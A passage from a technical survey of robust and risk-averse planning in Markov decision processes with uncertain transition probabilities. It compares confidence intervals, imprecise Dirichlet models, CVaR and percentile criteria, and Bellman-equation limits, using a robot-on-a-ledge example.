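Letting tᵢ approach 0 and then 1 gives the lower and upper limits. Before any data, these are 0 and 1 for every outcome. With s = 2, the limits for a fall after 20 safe trials are 0 and 2/22 (about 0.091).

This upper limit is the highest forecast any prior in the set can give for the next step. It does not bound the fall probability itself. A robot with a true fall probability of 0.091 would complete 20 trials safely about 15% of the time, so 0.091 would be about an 85% upper confidence bound.

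| Method | Upper limit after 20 safe trials | After 200 | After 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoeffding, two-sided 95% | 0.304 | 0.096 | 0.030 |
| Exact binomial, one-sided 95% | 0.139 | 0.015 | 0.0015 |
| Imprecise Dirichlet, s = 2 | 0.091 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |

The planner must still choose a prior strength when using the imprecise model. With s = 10, the upper limit after 20 trials would be 0.333. *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022) reports that Walley suggested a value of at most 2. However, *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) concludes that s = 2 leads to learning too fast from zero counts, which is the robot's situation.

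### Covering all transitions, at all times

The worst-case value is a valid bound if every true row lies in its ambiguity set. If a model has 1,000 uncertain transitions and the interval for each has a 5% error rate, up to 50 intervals will miss the true probability on average. The usual remedy is to apply the union bound, under which the probability that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of their error rates. To keep the overall error rate at most δ with m transitions, the planner computes each interval with an error rate of δ/m.

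The number of trials this correction requires grows slowly with the number of transitions, because the error rate enters the formulas through a logarithm. For 1,000 transitions, the correction raises the exact one-sided bound after 20 safe trials from 0.139 to 0.391. About 66 safe trials per action would bring the bound back to 0.139, little more than three times as many as a single transition needs.

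The planner has to divide the allowed error rate among the transitions, not the width of the interval. The preprint of *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula that divides the Hoeffding radius by the number of transitions, so the intervals become narrower as the model grows. For the three outcomes on the ledge, this formula gives a radius of 0.101, compared with 0.346 from the union bound. A robot with a fall probability just above 0.101 would complete 20 trials without falling about 12% of the time, and the interval would then exclude the true probability. The error rate for falling alone would therefore exceed the intended 5%.

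A separate problem arises if the planner recomputes the intervals as data arrive and stops when they look good enough. A 95% guarantee for a sample size fixed in advance does not cover a stopping time that depends on the results. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that for a small enough error rate, there is a transition probability that the standard intervals are certain to miss eventually if the planner recomputes them after every trial. They conclude that this flaw invalidates the correctness proofs in six earlier papers, including the one by Suilen and colleagues. They found no case where the existing programs based on Hoeffding's inequality failed reliably, which they attribute to how conservative the inequality is.

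Their solution is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with the stated probability. One version uses a beta prior but does not depend on the prior being right. Under a flat Beta(1,1) prior for "fall" against "no fall", the forecast probability of 20 safe steps is

(1/2) · (2/3) · (3/4) ⋯ (20/21) = 1/21

The planner divides this by (1 − q)^20, the probability of the same data if the fall probability is q. If q is the true value, the ratio averages 1 at every step, and by Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The planner can therefore rule out every q for which the ratio is 20 or more, which leaves values up to 0.261. The two-sided exact interval ends at 0.168, but it is valid for only one look at the data. The wider interval remains valid even if the planner checks after every trial and stops at any time. A poor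 choice of prior would widen the interval further, but the guarantee would still hold.

### Linearly updating intervals

Suilen and colleagues also propose a method that gives up this kind of guarantee in return for flexibility. Each transition starts with a prior interval from L to U and a range of prior strengths from n₁ to n₂, which act like a minimum and maximum number of earlier trials. After N trials with k results of the relevant type, the new limits are

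L′ = (nL + k) / (n + N) and U′ = (nU + k) / (n + N)

The prior strength n normally takes its higher value, n₂. A prior-data conflict occurs when an observed frequency falls outside its prior interval. If any outcome in the row has a frequency above its upper limit, all the upper limits in that row use n₁ instead. If any has a frequency below its lower limit, all the lower limits in the row use n₁. The planner then adds N to both strengths. With a single strength s and a prior interval from 0 to 1, this method is the imprecise Dirichlet model.

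Suppose experience on other ledges suggests a fall probability between 0.01 and 0.10, with a strength between 10 and 100. The intervals for advancing and staying are wide, from 0.30 to 0.90 and from 0.01 to 0.50. If the robot falls once in 20 trials, advances 17 times and stays twice, the data agree with the prior, and the interval for a fall narrows slightly to between 0.017 and 0.092. If it falls 10 times, advances 8 times and stays twice, the fall frequency of 0.5 is above its upper limit. The new limits are

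(100 · 0.01 + 10)/120 = 0.092 and (10 · 0.10 + 10)/30 = 0.367

so the interval becomes three times as wide as it was before the trials. A single Dirichlet prior with a total concentration of 100 and a mean fall probability of 0.05 would react much less. Its mean would rise to 0.125, and its standard deviation only from 0.022 to 0.030.

Widening is a sensible response to a surprise, but the new interval still excludes the observed frequency of 0.5. Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that linearly updating intervals cannot provide a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, meaning a stated precision with a stated confidence. These intervals can also become too narrow when there is no conflict. With Suilen and colleagues' settings, 10,000 trials in one batch give an interval about 0.001 wide. If the true probability is 0.5, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of 0.005,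 so the interval contains the true value less than a tenth of the time.

The method has an advantage when the transition probabilities change. If the planner caps the prior strengths, old data lose influence and the intervals can adapt. Suilen and colleagues swapped the probabilities in one test problem after between 100 and 100,000 runs, and their method was the only one tested that reached the best policy both before and after the swap. They excluded Hoeffding intervals from this comparison because those assume a fixed distribution.

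### What the benchmarks show

For problems with fixed probabilities, Suilen and colleagues compared linearly updating intervals with Hoeffding-based "PAC intervals" with an error rate of 0.01, point estimates from the peak of a Dirichlet posterior, and intervals from the reinforcement learning algorithm UCRL2. They repeated each experiment 100 times on a 30-state chain, a slippery 10-by-10 grid with traps, an aircraft collision problem, a choice among 99 options with different success rates, and two versions of a betting game. The linearly updating intervals produced an optimal policy first in all six problems, although the PAC intervals did about equally well on the chain and the grid.

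In the chain, the best action moves the agent forward with probability 0.95 and otherwise sends it back to the start. A second action reverses these probabilities, and a third makes the two results equally likely. The best policy reaches the end in about 69 steps on average, but choosing the second action in the last state before the end raises the average to about 1,300. All three interval methods chose wrong actions at some stage. The linearly updating and PAC intervals needed about 100 runs to recover and find the best policy, while UCRL2 needed more than 100,000.

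In the harder betting game, the player starts with 10 coins, can bet six times and wins each bet with probability 0.2. The point estimates led to poor policies that took almost 10,000 runs to correct. The interval methods used the best policy throughout, but Suilen and colleagues note that a robust policy is optimal by default when the chance of winning is so low, so this result is little evidence of how well those methods learned. The point estimates were also the most likely to overestimate how well their policy would perform. The interval methods generally gave conservative predictions, with some exceptions.

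The comparison with UCRL2 is uneven because Suilen, Simão and colleagues (2022) applied UCRL2's radius for a whole row to each separate probability, as they explain in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Supplementary Material)*. On the chain, that radius stays above 1 until the agent has tried an action more than 6,000 times, so the intervals contain no information before then.

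The PAC intervals in the test may not have been valid either. If the experiments used the formula in the preprint, the intervals were too narrow. They were also centred on Dirichlet estimates with every prior parameter set to 10, whereas Hoeffding's inequality applies to observed frequencies. For the robot on the ledge, this prior would centre the interval for the probability of a fall at 0.19 after 20 trials without a fall. The benchmarks are good evidence that planning with linearly updating intervals finds good policies quickly, but they do not show how it compares with planning with correctly constructed confidence intervals.

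The method also offers limited safety because, during learning, the agent follows an optimistic policy, which plans for the best case within the intervals. It uses the cautious policy only as the final output. A robot that learned this way on a real ledge would readily try dangerous actions.

The method also assumes that the planner knows which transitions are possible. As with a single Dirichlet, any outcome the planner leaves out has probability zero, so no worst case will include it. Kueffner and colleagues explain that guarantees over an unlimited horizon require some such knowledge, because a finite sample can always miss a sufficiently rare transition. Knowing a minimum for all non-zero probabilities is enough. If that minimum is 0.05, for example, 59 trials without a fall rule out falling with 95% confidence.

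### Are simultaneous worst cases too cautious?

Critics of robust planning object that it assumes everything goes wrong at once. Suppose the robot must take one step on each of ten ledges, and has already completed 20 trials on each without falling. Using the union bound for joint 95% confidence, the exact upper limit on each fall probability is 0.233. The worst-case chance of at least one fall is then 1 − (1 − 0.233)^10, or 0.929. But if every fall probability were 0.233, the chance of no falls in the 200 trials would be about 1 in 10²³. So although each interval is reasonable on its own, the data are overwhelming evidence against all ten probabilities being at their upper limits.

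The most direct reply is to use a set that links the rows. The trials can be grouped into 20 rounds, each with one step on every ledge. All 20 rounds were safe, so the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the chance of a fall in a new round is 0.139. Within this set, any one ledge can still be fairly dangerous, but they cannot all be that dangerous at once. The bound is even lower than the expected risk of 0.359 under independent flat priors, because those priors give each ledge a one-in-three chance of a fall before any trials.

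Linked sets make the worst case harder to compute because the worst row in one state depends on the rows chosen elsewhere. The opponent can no longer treat each state separately, so the simple update fails. The bound of 0.139 also applies only to a route fixed in advance. A planner who compares many routes and picks the one with the best record needs another union bound, this time over the routes.

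Meggendorfer and colleagues get some of the same benefit within an ordinary robust MDP. When a state has only one way in, they estimate the probability of passing through the whole sequence instead of each step separately. They also skip transitions that cannot affect the result, so the error rate is shared among fewer intervals. In a model of a protocol for assigning network addresses, these changes and better intervals reduced the number of simulated runs needed for the same precision from 8,880 to 112. The saving depends on the structure of the problem, and in another protocol the number fell only from 56,160 to 24,732.

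Replacing Hoeffding intervals with exact ones made less difference on its own. It reduced the number of samples by a factor of 1.28 on average in the worst case, which is an outcome that occurs half the time. The gain is larger for rare events such as falls. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) uses exact intervals with a union bound in all its experiments for this reason, describing them as typically tighter than Hoeffding's.

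Kueffner and colleagues went further and dropped the separate intervals. Their best method tests whole rows against the data and finds the lowest average value among the rows that remain. On a set of standard models, it needed on average 1.3 times as many samples as the best method for each model. A corrected version of a 2019 method, the only other sound approach they knew of, needed 50 times as many, or about 38 times the average for their best method. Their method's guarantee also holds when the data are checked repeatedly.

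The simplest way to reduce excessive caution is to collect more data. With 2,000 safe trials on each ledge, the worst-case chance of a fall somewhere on the ten-ledge route drops from 0.929 to 0.026, even with separate intervals. Running these trials is practical in a simulator, but could destroy a real robot. Both Meggendorfer and colleagues and Kueffner and colleagues assume that the planner is free to enter unsafe states while collecting data.

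A planner with few trials and no safe way to run more may find that every useful policy has an unacceptable worst case. Refusing to act is then correct given the chosen set, though the evidence may not justify it. A planner willing to use a posterior can choose the set so that a policy's worst-case value corresponds to a chosen low quantile of its value under the posterior.

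## Planning for a bad quantile or tail average of the posterior

A planner can keep the posterior and still be cautious by judging each policy on its results in unfavourable models, such as the worst 5% of the posterior. This approach falls between averaging over every model and planning for the worst model in a set. A very unlikely model has little influence on the plan, but good results in favourable models cannot make up for bad results in unfavourable ones.

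### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Russel and Petrik, in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, a University of New Hampshire poster, give an example with one action and three possible next states, worth 10, 5 and −1. A flat prior and 11 observed transitions (4, 6 and 1) lead to a Dirichlet(5,7,2) posterior. The expected value of the action is

V = 10p₁ + 5p₂ − p₃

which is uncertain because the row is uncertain. Its posterior mean is (50 + 35 − 2)/14, or 5.93. The average squared value of the next state is 48.36 and the square of the mean is 35.15, so the Dirichlet covariances give V a variance of (48.36 − 35.15)/15, or 0.88, and a standard deviation of 0.94.

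Sampling gives the rest of the distribution. With 10,000 draws, the 2,000th smallest V estimates the lower 20% quantile, 5.16, with a standard error of about 0.015. The 2,000 smallest values average about 4.6.

The true row in the example is (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), for which V is 5.3. The observed frequencies give 6.27 and the posterior mean is 5.93, so both are too high, while the 20% quantile is slightly below the truth. (The poster prints 5.8 for the quantile and 6.3 for the true value. Neither follows from its inputs: 43% of the posterior lies below 5.8.)

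For a general policy, V is the expected total reward under a given model. The value at risk (VaR) at level δ is the largest number y such that V is at least y with posterior probability 1 − δ. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of V over the models where V is at or below the VaR. In the example, the VaR at 20% is 5.16 and the CVaR is about 4.6. If a second action had a known value of 5.5, a planner would choose it under either of these measures but not under the mean.

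When V is a risk rather than a reward, the bad tail is the upper one. The 95% credible bound of 0.127 on the robot's fall probability is therefore its VaR at 5%. The CVaR is the average fall probability over the worst 5% of the posterior, which is 0.127 + (1 − 0.127)/23 = 0.165.

VaR doesn't measure how bad outcomes are beyond the quantile. In the earlier choice between two ledges for 1,000 robots, the first has an expected 43 falls with no model uncertainty, and the second has a 1/23 chance of being so weak that every robot falls. Because 1/23 is less than 5%, the second ledge's VaR at that level is zero falls, so a planner using VaR would choose it. Its CVaR at the same level is 870 falls, so a planner using CVaR would choose the first.

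### Risk about the model and risk about outcomes

A planner can also apply both measures to the outcomes themselves. Suppose the robot takes one step, either on a well-tested ledge with a known fall probability of 1/23 or on the ledge with 20 trials, where 1/23 is only the posterior mean. Falls make up 1/23 of all outcomes on either ledge, so they make up (1/23)/0.05, or 87%, of the worst 5% of outcomes. A planner who looks only at outcomes therefore has no reason to prefer either ledge, while one who uses the 5% VaR over models compares fall probabilities of 0.043 and 0.127 and prefers the well-tested ledge.

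The case for averaging supports the first planner, since the chance of a fall is the same under the posterior. The second planner's preference makes more sense if the posterior may be wrong, or if the same policy will run many times. Rigter (2022), in the Oxford thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, points out that luck averages out over many runs. But an error in the model affects every run in the same direction.

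Rigter's method covers both kinds of uncertainty with a single measure, the CVaR of the total reward in Duff's Bayes-adaptive MDP, where the counts are part of the state. It searches a tree of possible histories and uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses which options to evaluate when each evaluation takes a lot of computation.

Over several steps, the total outcome does reflect doubt about the model. Suppose the robot takes ten steps from the same position, and a tether catches it whenever it falls. The expected number of falls is 0.43 on either ledge. But in the worst 5% of runs, the average is 2.17 falls on the well-tested ledge and 2.63 on the uncertain one, because the worst runs on the uncertain ledge include those where the true chance of falling is higher than expected.

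*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) applies one risk measure to the randomness in outcomes and another to uncertainty about the model. In its example, a policymaker wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but is unsure of the income distribution. Pooling the two uncertainties means combining the possible distributions into one, weighted by the policymaker's beliefs, and taking the average income of its bottom 5%. The layered version computes that average for each possible distribution, then averages the results over the worst half of the distributions.

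With the same two levels, the layered measure separates the two ledges. For a fall probability p, the share of falls among the worst 5% of outcomes is 20p, up to a maximum of 1. This share is 87% on the well-tested ledge and averages 93% over the worse half of the posterior on the uncertain ledge. Han and colleagues say the layered measure is clearly fairer and more rational, but this depends on whether the planner has a reason to treat doubt about the model differently from ordinary chance. The layered measure also needs two risk levels instead of one.

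Their planning method applies both layers at every step. It alternates between updating the posterior and recomputing values, and they prove that it converges to a near-optimal policy for the training environment. They tested it in two numerical experiments and on hedging financial options, against methods including ordinary Q-learning and two worst-case learning methods.

### Percentile optimisation

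Delage and Mannor (2007), in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, proposed choosing the policy with the best quantile. In the form that later papers use, the planner looks for a policy π and a number y that solve

maximise y subject to Pr(V_π ≥ y) ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability is over the posterior. This is the same as maximising the VaR of the policy's value. Setting δ to 0.5 maximises the median, and setting it to 0 maximises the worst case.

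Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, see two practical advantages of the percentile criterion over maximising the average. Errors in the model are less likely to make the policy fail badly, and y is a lower bound on the policy's true value with posterior probability 1 − δ. If y is too low, the people responsible can collect more data or choose another approach before deploying anything.

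This kind of planning is computationally difficult. Delage and Mannor (2010) found in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* that some forms of the problem can be solved efficiently and others are highly intractable. Later papers describe the general problem as NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Estimating the quantile of one policy by sampling is easy, but with 100 states and 4 actions there are about 10⁶⁰ policies that pick one action per state. The objective is also not convex, so a method that improves a policy step by step can stop at a poor one.

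One way around this is a second-order approximation of the policy's value, like the one Mannor and colleagues used to study bias and variance. Russel and Petrik say this approach gives good solutions with manageable computation, but has no guarantees and is not general.

Such an approximation gives no guarantee, because it can overestimate or underestimate the bound, as the robot example shows. Suppose the planner assumes a normal distribution with the second-order mean and the first-order standard deviation. For the probability of at least one fall in ten steps, the approximate 95% bound is 0.763, slightly above the exact 0.744. For two falls in two steps, it is 0.0096, below the exact 0.0162.

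### Ambiguity sets built from the posterior

A planner who wants a guarantee can turn the posterior into an ambiguity set and solve the resulting robust MDP. If the set contains 95% of the posterior probability, then with at least that probability a policy's value is no lower than its worst-case value over the set. The worst-case value is therefore a lower bound on the 5% quantile of the policy's value. This bound holds for the robust policy, though another policy may have a higher 5% quantile.

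Behzadian and colleagues build the set from samples. For a model with S states and A actions, the planner does the following:

1. Draw many complete models from the posterior.
2. For each state and action, average the sampled rows to find the centre of the set.
3. Measure the distance of each sampled row from the centre, for example as the sum of the absolute differences between their entries.
4. Sort the distances and choose a radius that includes a fraction 1 − δ/(SA) of the sampled rows.

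The division by SA in step 4 applies the union bound.

The shape of the set matters as much as its size. In an example from Behzadian and colleagues, the row has a Dirichlet(10,10,1) posterior and the outcomes pay 0.25, 0.25 and −1, so only the third probability affects the expected reward. A set that treats all three probabilities alike has to allow for large errors in the third to cover 80% of the samples, so it guarantees an expected reward of only −0.06. Behzadian and colleagues give errors in the third probability more weight when measuring distance, which makes the set narrow in that direction and wide in the others, and raises the guarantee to 0.16.

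That figure is slightly too high. The third probability follows Beta(1,20), so the exact 20% quantile of the expected reward is 0.153, and no valid guarantee can exceed it. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2023) gives 0.17 for the same quantile. Sampling could explain both errors. Lobo and colleagues used 100 draws for a credible region in this example, and a quantile estimated from that many draws has a standard error of about 0.012.

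Behzadian and colleagues tested their sets on five standard problems with δ = 0.05. The table shows how far the guarantee falls below the best return in the posterior mean model, as a fraction of that return. If that return is positive, a figure above 1 means the guarantee is negative.

| Problem | Uniform set | Optimised set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swimming up a river | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Replacing a machine | 1.56 | 0.41 |
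| Controlling a pest population | 5.24 | 1.84 |
| Managing an inventory | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.77 | 0.12 |

The optimised sets reduced the loss by an average factor of 2.8 with a posterior, but only 1.6 with confidence bounds. Even after optimisation, the inventory guarantee was just a tenth of the return in the mean model, so a better-shaped set does not always produce a useful guarantee.

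Much of the remaining looseness comes from treating the rows separately. Suppose the robot takes one step on each of ten ledges, and each ledge's fall probability has a Beta(1,22) posterior. Sampling the ten probabilities together gives a 95% bound of 0.510 on the chance of at least one fall. With a union bound, the planner needs a 99.5% bound for each ledge, which is 0.214, and the worst-case chance of at least one fall rises to 0.910. Behzadian and colleagues acknowledge that the union bound makes their method impractical when there are many states and actions.

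### Taking the quantile directly

If the planner knew the value v(s′) of every next state, the best set would contain every row whose average next-state value is at least the chosen quantile, and its worst case would equal that quantile. Russel and Petrik draw this set as the part of the triangle on one side of a straight line. However, the values depend on the policy, which the planner has yet to find.

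Lobo and colleagues' algorithm works directly with the sampled rows instead of building a set. At each update, it computes the average next-state value under every sampled row, takes the α-quantile of these averages for each action, and picks the action with the highest quantile. It repeats this until the values converge. They prove that with α = δ/S, the resulting values are lower bounds on the policy's true value in every state at once, with posterior probability 1 − δ.

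A credible region has to cover the row in every direction, but the quantile depends on only one. In the New Hampshire example, a normal approximation to the posterior gives a 20% quantile of 5.14, while the worst value in an ellipse holding 80% of the models is 4.25. The gap grows with the number of next states. Lobo and colleagues show that, for large samples, a 95% credible region must extend further than their implicit set in at least one direction, by a factor that their formula gives as 1.5 for three next states, 2.5 for ten and 6.7 for a hundred.

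Their tests used Dirichlet priors and a separate sample of posterior models for evaluation. The table gives the 5th percentile of the expected return over those models, so higher is better.

| Method | River | Inventory | Population, small sample | Population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantile at each update | 68.5 | 458 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
| The same, assuming a normal posterior | 67.3 | 453 | −4,006 | −4,570 |
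| Credible region, uniform | 67.3 | 370 | −5,615 | −6,013 |
| Credible region, optimised | 67.9 | 454 | −5,290 | −5,408 |
| Soft-Robust baseline | 61.8 | 461 | −3,647 | −6,933 |
| Hoeffding intervals | 51.5 | 0 | −8,648 | −9,127 |

The quantile method was clearly better than the credible regions on the population problems. On the river problem these methods differed by less than the margin of error, and on the inventory problem the Soft-Robust baseline did slightly better. The test models came from the same posterior as the training models, so the results show that the method optimises the quantile well, but not that the posterior was right.

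The method still uses a union bound over states. On the ten-ledge route, where each row has only one harmful direction, it would give about the same 0.91 as the ambiguity set.

Sampling is also expensive. For one update, Lobo and colleagues show that an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − ζ takes roughly

ln(2/ζ) / (2η²ε²)

draws, where η is the posterior density at the quantile. For the New Hampshire example, an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 10,000 draws. Demanding levels are worse, because the density is low in the tail. With 50 states and δ = 0.05, α is 0.001, and only one draw in a thousand lands beyond the quantile. The credible regions have the same problem. With 400 rows, each radius has to exclude just one draw in 8,000.

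To reduce computation, Lobo and colleagues propose the normal version in the table, which needs only the mean and covariance of each row of transition probabilities. It did nearly as well as the sampled quantile on three of the four problems. It would be less suitable for the robot, because the normal approximation underestimates the 95% bound on the fall probability.

### Bayesian risk MDPs

Taking a quantile at each update is one case of a Bayesian risk MDP, in which any risk measure ρ can replace the average over the posterior:

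V(s) = maxₐ { R(s,a) + γ · ρ[ Σ_s′ p(s′) · V(s′) ] }

The row p is a draw from the posterior for that state and action. If ρ is the ordinary average, the equation reduces to the posterior mean model. Over several steps, the equation uses a new draw of the row at each step, even when the run returns to the same state, whereas a fixed but unknown ledge would keep the same row throughout.

In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhou (2025) use CVaR for ρ and show that, under a fixed policy, the cautious value is on average lower than the true value. The gap grows with the level of risk aversion and shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations.

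In the New Hampshire example, the average over the worst fifth of the posterior is about 1.35 below the mean. With a hundred times as much data in the same proportions, it is 0.14 below. The gap shrinks faster for a robot that never falls. The 5% CVaR of its fall probability exceeds the mean by 0.122 after 20 safe trials and by 0.015 after 200, an eightfold reduction for ten times the data.

So the planner doesn't have to reduce its caution by hand. But the theorem assumes the number of observations of every state-action pair the policy uses grows in proportion to the total. It doesn't cover an action that the agent avoids.

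Some objectives are not a sum of rewards, and then even this step-by-step equation is unavailable. Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, consider losses that depend on how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. The loss must be convex in these frequencies. To minimise its CVaR over the posterior, the planner would:

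1. Draw r models from the posterior and compute the current policy's loss in each.
2. Keep the models whose losses are at or above the chosen quantile.
3. Average the gradients of the loss over those models, where a gradient shows how the loss would change with small changes to the policy.
4. Adjust the policy in the direction that reduces the average loss, and repeat.

After T repetitions the error is of order 1/√T + 1/√r, so halving it takes about four times as many repetitions and four times as many draws. The guarantee covers convergence to a policy that small changes no longer improve, which may not be the best policy. Wang and colleagues prove convergence to the best policy for a version that gathers new data in episodes.

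### Caution and exploration

Caution can stop an agent from learning whether an uncertain option is better. Suppose option K succeeds with a known probability of 0.45, and option U has an unknown success probability with a uniform prior. A planner that uses the posterior mean rates U at 0.5 and tries it, while one that uses the 20% quantile rates U at 0.2 and stays with K. Choosing K provides no data about U, so the second planner's estimate stays at 0.2 and it never tries U, even if U would succeed every time.

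Delage and Mannor's 2007 paper included a strategy for deciding where to spend money, time or computation on reducing the uncertainty. Wang and Zhou rely on randomness instead. Their agent estimates the risk-averse values from a limited number of posterior draws and follows the resulting policy, so it sometimes tries an uncertain option because the draws are favourable by chance. The agent uses more draws when it is set to be more risk-averse. Wang and Zhou prove that the average regret per step tends to zero, both in general MDPs and in a bandit problem where the rewards depend on the context.

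Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, object that the earlier regret analysis depends on an added bonus for rarely tried actions. The bonus is largest at the start, when data are scarcest and mistakes are most likely. Their agent starts with a low quantile and raises it as data accumulate, especially for state-action pairs it has seldom visited, instead of using a bonus. A high quantile makes uncertain options look attractive because it rates them by their better possibilities.

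They prove that total regret over T steps grows roughly as √T, measured against either the true best policy or the best cautious one. They report strong results in both environments they tested, one that needed sustained exploration and one where exploratory mistakes were heavily penalized.

Song and colleagues want to avoid acting on unreliable estimates, a problem that more data solves. They distinguish this aim from safe exploration. A ledge can stay dangerous even when the robot knows the risk accurately. Suppose the robot has never tried to jump and has a flat Dirichlet(1,1,1) prior over the three outcomes of a jump. The cautious 90% quantile of its fall probability is 0.68, while the optimistic 10% quantile is 0.05. A schedule that moved from the first to the second over time would make jumping look much safer even if the robot never jumped. A planner that used such a schedule near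 a ledge would still need a separate limit on risk.

### Choosing the risk level

The choice of δ can change the plan, and the data do not determine δ. On a single step, a planner using VaR chooses the well-tested ledge if δ is below 37.6% and the uncertain ledge if δ is above it. If the fall probability may be at most 0.15, the uncertain ledge passes at δ = 5%, where the upper bound on that probability is 0.127, and fails at δ = 1%, where the bound is 0.189.

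Behzadian and colleagues defend small values such as 0.05 because they are common in practice and give meaningful guarantees without too much caution. Wang and Zhou see the choice as a way to express the decision-maker's attitude to risk, and as an advantage over a fixed worst case. Neither group says which value is right. The notation also varies between papers. The most cautious setting is a risk level near 1 in Wang and Zhou's paper, but a quantile level near 0 in Song and colleagues'.

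CVaR offers a better basis for choosing the level δ. Wang and colleagues explain that CVaR at level δ equals the worst average over all altered posteriors that raise no model's probability by more than a factor of 1/δ. A planner who thinks the bad models might deserve up to twice their posterior weight would use δ = 50%, which gives an average fall probability of 0.073. If the factor could be 20, the planner would use δ = 5% and get 0.165.

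This makes δ a judgement about how wrong the posterior might be, which is easier to discuss than a bare percentage. Reweighting protects only against errors in the weights, not against outcomes that the model leaves out.

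## Whether model uncertainty can be handled one step at a time

Most of the planning methods described so far use dynamic programming, which works one step at a time. It computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it, using a Bellman equation. It is fast because it stores a single number for each state, regardless of how the run reached that state. But if a transition probability is unknown and stays fixed, every visit to a state is evidence about all later visits. So step-by-step calculation on the original states cannot achieve some goals a planner may have, such as a good result in the worst 5% of models.

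### Static and resampled models

*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two assumptions about the unknown transition probabilities. A static model draws them once from the planner's distribution and keeps them for the whole run, while a resampled model draws them again, independently, at each step.

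Their example has two states and one action. At each step, the process stays in Start with an unknown probability X and otherwise moves to End, where it remains. Each step from Start earns a reward of 1, and steps from End earn nothing. The discount factor is 1/2, and X is uniform between 0 and 1.

If X were known, the value of Start would be

1 + X/2 + (X/2)² + ⋯ = 1/(1 − X/2)

In the static model, the expected value is the average of this over the uniform distribution, which is 2 ln 2, or 1.386. In the resampled model, the process stays with an average probability of 1/2 at every step, whatever happened before, so the value V satisfies

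V = 1 + ½ · ½ · V

and equals 4/3. The posterior mean model gives the same answer. Putting the static value of 1.386 into the right-hand side gives 1.347, so the static value does not satisfy this equation.

After ten steps, the process is still in Start with probability 1/11 in the static model but only 1/1,024 in the resampled one. This difference has little effect on the value when the discount factor is 1/2, but at 0.99 the static value is 4.65 and the resampled value is 1.98. The resampled model underestimates the value here, but if each step from Start gave a reward of −1 instead of 1, it would overestimate the value by the same amount.

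### Adding the visit count

The planner can recover the static value by adding one number to the state. After the process has stayed in Start t times, the posterior for X is Beta(t + 1, 1), and the probability of staying again is (t + 1)/(t + 2). The value of being in Start with count t is then

V(t) = 1 + ½ · (t + 1)/(t + 2) · V(t + 1)

Unrolling this from t = 0 gives

1 + (1/2)/2 + (1/4)/3 + (1/8)/4 + ⋯ = 2 ln 2

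which is the static value of 1.386. V(1) is 1.545, V(2) is 1.636, and the values approach 2 as the count grows. Start has a different value on each visit, and a method that stores one number per state has to replace all of them with 4/3.

This is a small Bayes-adaptive MDP. Step-by-step planning can therefore handle a static model exactly if the goal is the best average and the planner enlarges the state. Even so, finding the policy with the best average over just two equally likely static models is NP-hard, according to a 2007 proof by Le Tallec that Benyamine and colleagues cite.

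The extra state matters less as data accumulate. If the planner had already seen 100 stays and 100 exits, the posterior would be Beta(101,101), and the static and resampled values would differ by less than 0.001 at a discount factor of 1/2.

### Which criteria satisfy a Bellman equation

Benyamine and colleagues then ask which criteria work without extra state. In their framework, the planner computes a policy's expected discounted reward in each possible model and summarises the results with a risk measure ρ. Most of the criteria discussed so far use the average, VaR, CVaR or minimum as ρ. Dynamic programming works for ρ if applying ρ at every step always gives the same answer as applying it once to the total.

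They require this to hold in every MDP that meets two conditions. The transition probabilities in different states are independent, and the set of possible models is convex, so any mixture of two possible models is also possible. A posterior with independent Dirichlet rows meets both. They also assume that ρ has these properties:

- It is monotone. If one policy does at least as well as another in every model, ρ doesn't rate it lower.
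- It is law-invariant. Only the probability distribution of the results matters, so two policies with the same distribution get the same rating.
- It does not give every policy the same rating.

Under these assumptions, if the model is static, only the worst case and the best case over the possible models satisfy the Bellman equations. If the model is resampled, the average does too. This holds both for evaluating a given policy and for finding the best one. If ρ must instead be continuous, so that small changes in the distribution of results cause only small changes in the rating, no measure satisfies the equations for static models and only the average does for resampled ones.

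Earlier work had shown that the worst case, the best case and the resampled average satisfy the equations. The new result is that they are the only ones that do. Benyamine and colleagues think this explains why no new model compatible with dynamic programming has followed robust MDPs, despite much interest in VaR and CVaR.

A Dirichlet density is positive throughout the interior of the triangle, so under a Dirichlet posterior, fall probabilities arbitrarily close to 1 remain possible after any number of safe trials. The worst case over the whole posterior is therefore always a certain fall. To get a usable worst case, the planner has to choose a smaller set, such as a credible region.

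Changing the level of caution at each step does not help either. Benyamine and colleagues show that if applying one risk measure at every step gives the same result as applying another to the total, the two must be the same measure. So no choice of quantile for the individual steps gives exactly the 5% quantile of the total in every model. Consistent with this, the guarantee Lobo and colleagues prove for their quantile method is a lower bound on the policy's value, not an exact quantile.

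### Why CVaR and the entropic measure fail

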